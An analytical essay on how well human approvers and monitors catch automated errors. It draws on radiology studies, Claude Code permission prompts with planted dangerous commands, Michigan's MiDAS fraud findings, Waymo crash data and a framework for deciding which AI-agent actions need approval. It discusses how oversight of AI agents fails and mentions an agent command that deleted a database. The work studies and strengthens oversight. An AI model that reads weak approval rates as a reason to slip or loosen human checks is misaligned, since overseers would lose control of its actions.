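The radiologists were doing what an approver does, checking suggestions about images they had trained for years to read. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20 per cent of cases, those with moderate experience in 25 per cent, and the most experienced in 45 per cent, so even the experts were wrong more often than not. These figures slightly understate how often they caught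 the error, since a radiologist could reject the suggestion and then pick another wrong category.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and the combination tended to do better than both only where people alone were better than the AI alone.

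Two of the experiments show this pattern. In one, which involved picking out fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In the other, which involved identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

The hotel result doesn't mean that people caught none of the AI's errors. Let *c* be the share of its wrong answers that they corrected and *f* the share of its right answers that they spoiled. The AI was wrong in 27 per cent of cases and the pair in 31 per cent, so

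0.27(1 − *c*) + 0.73*f* = 0.31.

If people corrected 30 per cent of the AI's mistakes, they must also have changed about 17 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones. People can therefore catch a fair share of an AI's mistakes and still make the overall result worse.

In many of these experiments, the AI advised and the person decided, which is closer to level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale than to approving an action the AI proposes. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, so more tasks now resemble the hotel reviews, where the AI is the better judge, than the birds.

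### Permission prompts

Programmers who use AI agents now approve far more decisions than a laboratory study could collect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require user approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97 per cent of these approval requests.

That figure sounds damning, but an acceptance rate is not a catch rate. If *p* is the share of commands that are harmful, *c* the share of those that users refuse, and *f* the share of harmless commands that they refuse, then

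share refused = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If one command in a hundred is harmful, a user who refuses 3 per cent of commands could be stopping every harmful one and wrongly refusing about 2 per cent of the rest. The same user could also be refusing commands at random and stopping only about 3 per cent of the harmful ones.

Measuring how often approvers catch errors requires planting errors and counting how many people stop them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent for testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

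Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89.0 per cent). The testers stopped only six of the commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6 per cent. A person who approves by habit therefore adds almost nothing to a good automatic check.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default. The test probably lowered the human score, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. The announcement also omits how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked in the same sessions, and a check can reach 89 per cent by blocking too much. Still, real users could be much more careful than the testers, who caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and miss most of them. Anthropic still recommends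 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of real users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, both of which let commands run without a person approving each one.

The same users were far less likely to approve when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39 per cent of plans. Some of those rejections will have reflected changes of taste or purpose rather than corrections, but they suggest that people do read requests that are rare and concern something they have a view on.

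As users gain experience, they tend to move from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. The share of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5 per cent to around 9 per cent.

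Anthropic reads the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are watching actively. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. About a third were to supply missing context or a correction, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted the errors these users failed to interrupt. An interruption can also come too late, as it would have for the single command that wiped Jason Lemkin's database.

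### Fraud findings in Michigan

Experiments with planted errors are well controlled, but the stakes are low. A rough real-world equivalent took place in Michigan between October 2013 and August 2015, when the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. Staff took part in only some of the decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how the program compared claims with employers' records and flagged anyone who seemed to have been paid while drawing benefits. The program then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to the money. It found fraud if no answer arrived within 10 to 14 days, or if the person ticked "I needed the money", even if they had denied intentionally giving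 false information. One claimant had to repay $7,095 and faced a $28,380 penalty.

A contractor had recommended automation partly because, it said, "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". That reluctance may have helped catch errors.

The agency later reviewed the findings that people had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count:

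| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports often quote an error rate of 93 per cent instead. It comes from a first review of some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. A few weeks later, Michigan Public's *Unemployment agency official reassigned after thousands wrongly accused of fraud* (2017) gave the underlying numbers. Reviewers had upheld 1,462 of some 22,000 findings.

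The table does not give a catch rate directly, but one can be estimated under two assumptions. Suppose that both groups began with the same mix of cases, 85 wrong accusations and 15 right ones in every hundred, and that investigators never cleared anyone guilty. If 44 per cent of the remaining findings were wrong, the investigators must have left about 12 wrong accusations alongside the 15 right ones (12/27 ≈ 0.44). They would have thrown out 73 of the 85 wrong accusations, a catch rate of 86 per cent.

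But the two groups probably contained different kinds of cases from the start. The program could easily decide a case alone when the person never answered the questionnaire. Cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The reviewers then reversed every finding that rested only on a failure to reply. This was reasonable because silence doesn't prove fraud, but some of the people who didn't reply may have committed it. The rule therefore raised the reversal rate more in the group where failure to reply was more common.

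It is also unclear what "by computer" meant. In the press figures, 64 per cent of the reviewed findings were in that group. In court, the agency estimated that only about 14.8 per cent of its findings had potentially come from what the claimants' lawyers called auto-adjudication. The two figures must rest on different definitions. The court found that staff could open a case, record a missing reply or issue the finding, and that the amount of human input varied from case to case.

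Staff who did decide cases could use the same if-then rules as the program, which limited the errors they could catch. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of the reversals among the first 14,454 staff-involved cases to the agency's practice of spreading a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Suppose a man drew benefits for seven weeks while out of work, then found a job and earned $3,900 in the remaining six. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $300 a week, so he appears to have been working all along. The federal labour department later disallowed the practice. Reversals involving it made up about a third of the 14,454 cases, and an investigator following the agency's method would have approved these errors.

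The agency says that most of the people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. The program's error was about intent, which it had no way to determine.

Michigan's figures fit two explanations equally well: staff stopped many wrong accusations, or staff received better cases. Thousands of errors still got past human involvement, since 44 per cent of the 22,589 findings that involved staff, or nearly 10,000, were reversed.

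### What raises and lowers the catch rate

If human approval stops a share *c* of errors, and those errors would have done as much harm as the rest, removing approval multiplies the loss per error by 1/(1 − *c*). This multiplier varies widely across the measured catch rates.

| Approver | Catch rate | Loss per error without approval, compared with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | 1.05 times |
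| Claude Code testers overall | 13.6% | 1.16 times |
| Least experienced radiologists | 20% | 1.25 times |
| Most experienced radiologists | 45% | 1.8 times |
| Michigan investigators, if their cases were comparable | 86% | 7 times |

The lending example assumed that reviewers let only 15 per cent of errors through. Among these approvers, only Michigan's investigators might have come close to that rate, and their figure depends on an assumption that is probably false. If the company's reviewers approved out of habit, removing them would hardly change the loss per error.

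An approver's ability to catch errors depends more on what she can see than on how hard she tries. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that if a sound run and a faulty run leave exactly the same record, no checker who reads only that record can classify both correctly. Adding more checkers who read the same record doesn't help. In their example, an invented reference in a bibliography can have a plausible author, title, journal and year, and the only way to expose it is to search for the paper. Similarly, the nurse who sees a false blood pressure on a screen down the corridor can't tell that it is false until she walks to the bed. In Michigan, 15 per cent of the reversals in the staff-involved cases happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

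The approver also needs some ability that the machine lacks. People improved on the AI's bird identifications because they were better at identifying birds. An approver who is less skilled at the task than the machine will have trouble telling its rare mistakes from the many correct decisions that surprise her. An approver who is required to apply the same rules as the machine has no grounds for rejecting its decisions.

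How well monitors catch errors depends mostly on how much time they have to react and how much the task gives them to do. The driver in Tempe would have had 1.9 seconds to react on the straight road, while a programmer watching an agent edit a copy of a file may have minutes. Monitors with nothing to do turn their attention elsewhere, so passively watching a reliable machine is about the worst arrangement for catching errors.

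Approving and monitoring both get harder as errors become rarer. The testers who had clicked through 50 harmless requests caught fewer dangerous commands than those who had just started, although people who saw a dangerous command late may have differed in other ways. Bainbridge expected the same of operators whose equipment had run acceptably for a long time. When a company improves its machine, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Their approval rate wouldn't reveal this, because it would rise whether or not they caught a smaller share. The company would have to plant errors, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewers caught.

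## Whether rarer errors outweigh costlier ones

A company that knows what share of errors its reviewers catch can work out how much more harm the average error would do without them. To tell whether the whole system would be riskier, it also needs to know how often the machine makes errors. Driverless cars offer the best data on this. Police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, American operators have to report their driverless cars' crashes to NHTSA, and one operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive.

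The rate of injury crashes per mile already combines how often a car makes an error with how often those errors injure someone, so this test doesn't require a separate count of software errors. The rate also includes crashes that other drivers cause, but those happen to human drivers too.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its public safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which a Waymo car made contact, whoever was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved. The totals below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

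| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, total | Benchmark, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |

The gap is too wide for luck to explain, even with only three serious crashes. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent. Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report. Even if ten such cases were serious, the reduction would still be 78 per cent.

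Among injury crashes, the reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars had 88, which is 48 per cent fewer than the 169 the benchmark predicts. At intersections they had 15 injury crashes, 96 per cent fewer than the predicted 404.

In Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. The difference makes sense, because a driver can avoid hitting the car in front much more easily than he can influence the driver behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern across all American operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers the ratio is one to one.

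### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano describe the method in a peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles. They start with police records and traffic counts for the counties where Waymo operates, then keep only the data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, which leaves out freeways.

The human benchmark is based on the number of crashed vehicles instead of the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's figures include every Waymo car that crashes, so the human figures have to include both cars. Otherwise the benchmark would be too low and Waymo's cars would look worse than they are.

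The next step adjusts for location, because people crash more in dense districts. Divide the city into small areas, and let *b*ᵢ be the human crash rate in area *i* and *w*ᵢ the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The benchmark is

*B* = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + …

Suppose human drivers have 5 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If Waymo drives 70 per cent of its miles downtown, its human benchmark is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1. If the city's drivers do only 20 per cent of their driving downtown, they average 2.6, which would be an unfairly low benchmark for Waymo.

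The last step corrects for unreported crashes. The American road safety regulator estimates that police don't hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to include them. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's reduction would fall only from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons may understate its advantage.

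### Doubts about the comparison

The benchmark covers only surface streets, so it can't show how safe the cars are on freeways. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day because the traffic counts are annual averages.

The average driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A passenger might want to know how Waymo compares with a sober driver in a new car. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to build a benchmark for unimpaired drivers. The age of the car seems to matter little. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over about 25 million driverless miles and found that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

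Robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers the number of people who can get hurt. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the crashes Jang compared for severity, somebody was injured in 14 per cent of those with an empty driverless car, 44 per cent of those with a driverless car carrying passengers, and 66 per cent of those with human drivers. Empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. This reduces harm, but it isn't evidence of good driving. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes are down by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer, and it suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the overall gain.

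Waymo also does the analysis itself. It publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the work, and the crash counts come from reports it must file by law. But the company writes the descriptions in those reports, and Jang found that the wording can mislead. In 26 crashes, the coded contact points indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. A language model given only the written descriptions classified just seven of those crashes the same way.

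### What outsiders found

Teoh and his colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which also studied Tesla drivers for a month. They reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22 per cent of them to the police. They counted a deployed airbag as enough reason to report a crash, for example, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

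Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. For injury crashes it was 81 per cent lower, and Waymo's own figure was 82 per cent. The agreement is reassuring, although IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions.

Results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4 per cent higher. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, its best result for that measure in any city. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash and different years, so both may be right,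 but anyone quoting either should say which kind of crash it covers.

A more critical study by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans is summarized in *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*. It argued that robotaxis would replace professional drivers, so they should be compared with New York's taxis and Ubers. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 67 per cent fewer injury crashes than these drivers, but 1.5 times as many crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

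The choice of benchmark is reasonable, but the second result rests on very few crashes. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, points out that a third of the statistical case is a single crash in San Francisco, in which a speeding human driver hit a line of stopped cars and one of them bumped a Waymo. That implies about three crashes in all, and without this one Waymo's rate would be about the same as the professional drivers' rate. Even with all three, the sample is so small that Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from a third of the professional drivers' rate to more than four times as high. The study also compares driving in different cities, and Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes is four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Kelly McGuinness, who co-wrote the study, told Gothamist (*Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*) that Waymo's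 cars "just haven't driven enough" to support the claims made for them, and they also haven't driven enough to support the claim that they are more dangerous.

Total harm also depends on how far the cars drive. The study found that Waymo's taxis drive 1.71 miles for every mile they carry a passenger, about 15 per cent more than the 1.49 for New York's ride-hail cars. That would reduce an 82 per cent safety gain per mile to 79 per cent per passenger mile. A robotaxi that replaces a car trip would have to drive more than five times as far to cancel the gain, but if it replaces a walk or a bus ride, there may be no car crashes to prevent, and every mile adds risk. Waymo therefore uses the wrong calculation when it argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent to cause a net rise in crashes.

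### Why deaths are too rare to compare

Suppose Waymo's cars had driven 275 million miles, slightly more than their actual total, without a single death. Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation called the *rule of three*. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−*λn*).

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *λn* = ln 20 ≈ 3. Any rate above 3/*n* would therefore make a clean record very surprising, and 3/*n* is the usual upper limit. For 275 million miles it is

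3 / 275 million ≈ 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. That national figure includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets. Even 275 million miles without a death would barely show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than average, let alone 80 or 95 per cent fewer. To bring the upper limit on their death rate down to 0.2 per 100 million miles, they would need to drive 1.5 billion miles without a death. Waymo (2026) said in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, the remaining distance would take about six years.

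People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In one crash, in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, a human driver in a Tesla going 98 miles an hour hit cars waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the other cars.

On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo. The car was turning right and giving way to a pedestrian, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove off. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the report Waymo filed, comes with a note that being involved in a crash does not establish fault.

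A third death occurred in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. Police said a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

By these accounts, a human driver or rider started each of the three crashes. If the first two were the only fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars up to June 2026, its cars were in 0.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 2.7. The national rate for human drivers falls well within that range. It also counts deaths, whereas Waymo's rate counts its cars in fatal crashes.

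Waymo's cars do sometimes hit people. In January 2026, one struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica after she ran out from between stopped cars. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles an hour and braked before hitting her, and she reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) does not yet give a cause.

### Other companies and their missing miles

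Waymo's results don't apply to driverless cars in general. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared several kinds of driving in San Francisco, excluding freeways. The figures are old and the driverless samples are small, but this is one of the few comparisons that include a second driverless operator.

| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
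|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with a safety driver, 2020–22 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo without a driver, 2022–23 | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise without a driver, 2022–23 | 0.73 million | 44 | 60.5 |

Cruise's cars crashed about four times as often as Waymo's, although both companies ran Level 4 cars in the same city. It is less clear how Cruise compares with human drivers, because driverless operators had to report every crash, however minor, while Uber drivers may not have told Uber about all of theirs. Two earlier studies of San Francisco ride-hail drivers, which Cruise had cited, estimated the human crash rate at 36.2 and 50.5, but Chen and Shladover thought the method behind these estimates might have counted some crashes twice.

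A self-driving system can also be far worse than either company's. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, a free Level 4 driving program, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

Nobody outside Tesla can make this comparison for its robotaxis. Tesla reports crashes to NHTSA, but the law doesn't require operators to report mileage, and IIHS says that Waymo is the only company to publish its driverless miles. Without mileage, outsiders can't tell how often the cars crash for the distance they drive. Tesla publishes figures for its supervised system, but that system's safety depends on the driver as well as the software. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) adds that companies generally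 compare such figures with average driving instead of with similar cars and drivers.

Some of Tesla's reports describe crashes that happened while a person was driving the car remotely. In one Houston crash, a car had stopped on a dead-end street, and a remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 miles an hour, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Companies also classify their driverless cars differently. Waymo lists its cars as having no operator, while Cruise listed its own as having a remote one. Jang found that searching the 2021–24 reports only for crashes with no operator would return 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

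To compare companies, researchers would need each one's mileage, split by city, by road type and by whether anyone was supervising the car.

### A driverless car or a supervised one

Waymo's figures compare a driverless car with an ordinary person driving an ordinary car. The argument about approval is about the same machine with and without a person checking it. A driverless car can be much safer than an ordinary driver and still be more dangerous than the same car with a person monitoring it well.

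Waymo once published data on something close to the second comparison. In 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators at the wheel. When an operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the software had kept driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects. One happened in a car without an operator. The other 46 include 17 that really happened and 29 that happened only in simulation because the operator had prevented them.

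On these figures, the operators' catch rate was 29/46, or 63 per cent, and the cars would have had 2.7 times as many contacts without them. The operators also prevented five of the eight most severe events, those with an actual or expected airbag deployment. This supports the claim that a machine's errors do more harm when nobody can step in. These results are estimates, because Waymo had to model how other drivers would have reacted, and they concern human monitoring rather than human approval.

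Nobody has published a similar estimate for Waymo's current cars. If a monitor today could still prevent 63 per cent of injury crashes, the three arrangements would compare like this:

| Who is driving | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| An ordinary driver | 3.77 |
| A Waymo car alone | 0.67 |
| A Waymo car with a monitor as good as those of 2019 | 0.25 (hypothetical) |

The last figure is probably too low. Crashes are rarer now, and people watch less carefully when a machine hardly ever goes wrong, as the Uber operator in Tempe did. A monitor can also cause crashes by taking over at the wrong moment, much as the lender's reviewers overturned good decisions. As the car improves, a monitor has fewer crashes to prevent and could eventually make the car more dangerous, but nobody has measured whether Waymo's cars have reached that point.

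Chen and Shladover's table doesn't answer this question either, although it includes cars with and without safety drivers. The supervised group consists of cars from several companies, some of them running immature software. Companies tend to remove the safety driver only once the software is good, so a fall in crashes after that point doesn't mean that the driver was useless.

Whether more harm per error makes a system riskier therefore depends on what the system replaces. Waymo's cars cause far less injury than ordinary drivers on city streets, so rarer errors have more than made up for any extra harm per error. They may well be riskier than the same cars under a competent monitor, and the 2019 data suggest they were at the time. A low average can also hide a specific fault. For example, Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses during the period these figures cover.

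### Fields without such a record

The result for cars doesn't carry over to other fields just because a machine there also acts without human approval. In Michigan, reviewers reversed 85 per cent of the fraud findings that a program had made alone. Waymo removed its drivers after trained people had corrected the software over millions of miles and the company had studied each correction. Michigan had no comparable record of its program's errors.

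Error rates are also unusually easy to measure in driving. Crashes are hard to miss, miles are a natural unit of exposure, and IIHS could draw on 222 billion miles of human driving for comparison. Error rates are harder to measure for an AI agent that pays invoices, because its owner may not discover a wrong payment for months, one payment may be far riskier than another, and hardly any company has counted how often its human clerks make the same mistake.

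A clean record is also less reassuring when a single error could be very expensive. Suppose the agent has made 10,000 payments without a serious loss. By the rule of three, the chance of one could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 per payment. If such a loss would cost $1 million, the expected loss could be as much as $300 per payment, which is more than most companies would spend to have someone check it. The calculation assumes that the next payment resembles the previous ones. If the developer has installed a new model, the payments made before the change may not be a reliable guide to its error rate.

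## Deciding which decisions may go without approval

Human review can be worth the effort and still take too long. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 13 metres a second. If a person needed five seconds to review each braking decision, the car would travel 67 metres before it started braking. Britain's Highway Code gives 23 metres as the typical stopping distance from that speed, including the driver's reaction time.

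Even if a human reviewer decided instantly, the car would travel some distance while waiting for the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median delay between its cars and its remote assistants of about 150 milliseconds each way for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels four to seven metres in that time, and it would go farther while the assistant considered the picture.

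A loan application can wait two days, which is more than enough time for a proper review if one takes 20 minutes. A new version of a car's software can wait for weeks, so Waymo's executives have time to approve it.

Even when there is time to review any one decision, there may be too many to review them all. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each loan application can finish 24 in an eight-hour day. If 240 arrive in a day, the lender needs ten reviewers, or one who spends only two minutes on each. Staffing also has to cover busier periods than the average day, because machines that run the same software tend to need help at the same time.

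### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before crossing, which is close to having a person approve each decision.

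According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with failed traffic lights that day, but a surge in their requests for confirmation created a backlog. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that some lights had failed by noon without causing the cars notable trouble, but that at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service.

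Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Ordinary traffic jams caused some of the stops, so 1,593 overstates how often a car was stuck waiting for an assistant. Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the area, so some must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

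SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. A car that waits beside a school bus delays its passenger by a minute, but here hundreds of cars waited on the same streets and did harm. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant might then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if each car's request is handled separately.

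A short calculation shows how a team with plenty of spare capacity can run out of it. Let *R* be the number of reviewers, *s* the minutes a reviewer spends on one request, and *d* the minutes a car drives between requests. Each car needs a reviewer for a share *s*/(*d* + *s*) of the time, so the largest fleet that the team can serve is

*N* = *R*(*d* + *s*)/*s*.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If each request takes half a minute, 70 assistants can serve 8,470 cars that each drive for an hour between requests, but only 770 that each drive for five minutes. These times are invented because the companies have not disclosed the real ones. Seven companies answered a senator's questions about remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*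 (2026).

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there request confirmation less often. The company said the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had to change to suit a larger fleet.

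Waymo therefore dealt with the shortage of reviewers mainly by reducing the need for reviews. This is sensible if reviewers nearly always answered "yes", but it removes a useful check if they often answered "no". Waymo's accounts of the power cut don't include how often they gave each answer.

### Five criteria

An organisation with few reviewers has to choose where to use them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes setting the limit for each kind of action instead of for a whole system. The framework is meant for software security, where AI models now write code, defend it and attack it to find weaknesses. It uses five criteria:

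- *severity*: how much harm a wrong action would do;
- *reversibility*: whether people can undo the action, and how quickly;
- *time available*: how long the decision can wait, compared with how long a competent person needs to review it;
- *independent check*: whether anything other than the acting model can test the action;
- *exposure to manipulation*: whether an adversary can shape the information behind the action.

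A machine may act with full freedom only if the action is mild, quickly reversible, easy to check independently and hard to manipulate. If the action fails one of these conditions, the machine may still act within limits a person has set in advance, as long as someone can stop it and inspects a sample of its actions afterwards. The same arrangement applies when there is no time for review, provided the action is reversible or independently checkable. If there is time, a person must approve any action that is severe or irreversible. The machine may only advise if the action cannot be independently checked and is either severe or open to manipulation.

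Changing the limits is always a job for people. An agent that can raise its own spending limit doesn't really have one.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion, because it "converts an error into a cost". The independent check may be the hardest criterion to judge, since a second AI model can look independent without being so. Ghanem's test is to divide the share of the first model's errors that the checker misses by the share of other errors that it misses. A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently. Suppose a checker misses 10 per cent of errors that engineers have planted, but 30 per cent of those made by the model it is checking. The ratio is 3, and a company that judged the checker by the planted errors would badly overestimate its protection. In one experiment that Ghanem cites, researchers combined five AI-written programs by majority vote and got less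 than half the gain in reliability that independent programs would have given.

People can lose their independence too. The radiologists who followed false suggestions saw each suggestion alongside the image. Ghanem proposes that approvers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This should make approval more useful, but it takes longer, so the same staff can review fewer decisions.

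Liu and colleagues grade the whole agent instead, and a high score on any one of their twelve dimensions puts it in the top risk tier. An office agent that can delete records would be in that tier even when it was only sending reminders. This is a reasonable way to decide how closely to audit the agent, but the office can't use it to decide which actions someone should approve.

Neither scheme includes a score for how often the machine is wrong. This matters for frequent and inexpensive decisions, because the lender's reviewers were worth their fee only above an error rate of about 0.29 per cent. It matters less for severe and irreversible actions, because even 10,000 payments without a serious loss can't rule out a ruinous one. Ghanem also lets each organisation decide what counts as "high" or "low", so two hospitals could apply the same rule to the same pump and reach opposite conclusions.

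### Four actions

The table applies the criteria roughly to four actions.

| Action | Severity | Reversible? | Time for review | Independent check | Open to manipulation? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a possible pedestrian | High | Not after a collision | None | A second sensor | Slightly | No approval, within set limits |
| Refusing a benefit | High | Partly | Days or weeks | For earnings, not for intent | Somewhat | Approval, or advice only if intent matters |
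| Deleting a live database with no backup | High | No | Hours | Seldom | Yes, if the agent reads outside text | Approval, or advice only |
| Sending a routine reminder | Low | No, but easy to correct | Hours | The appointment record | Slightly | No approval, with spot checks |

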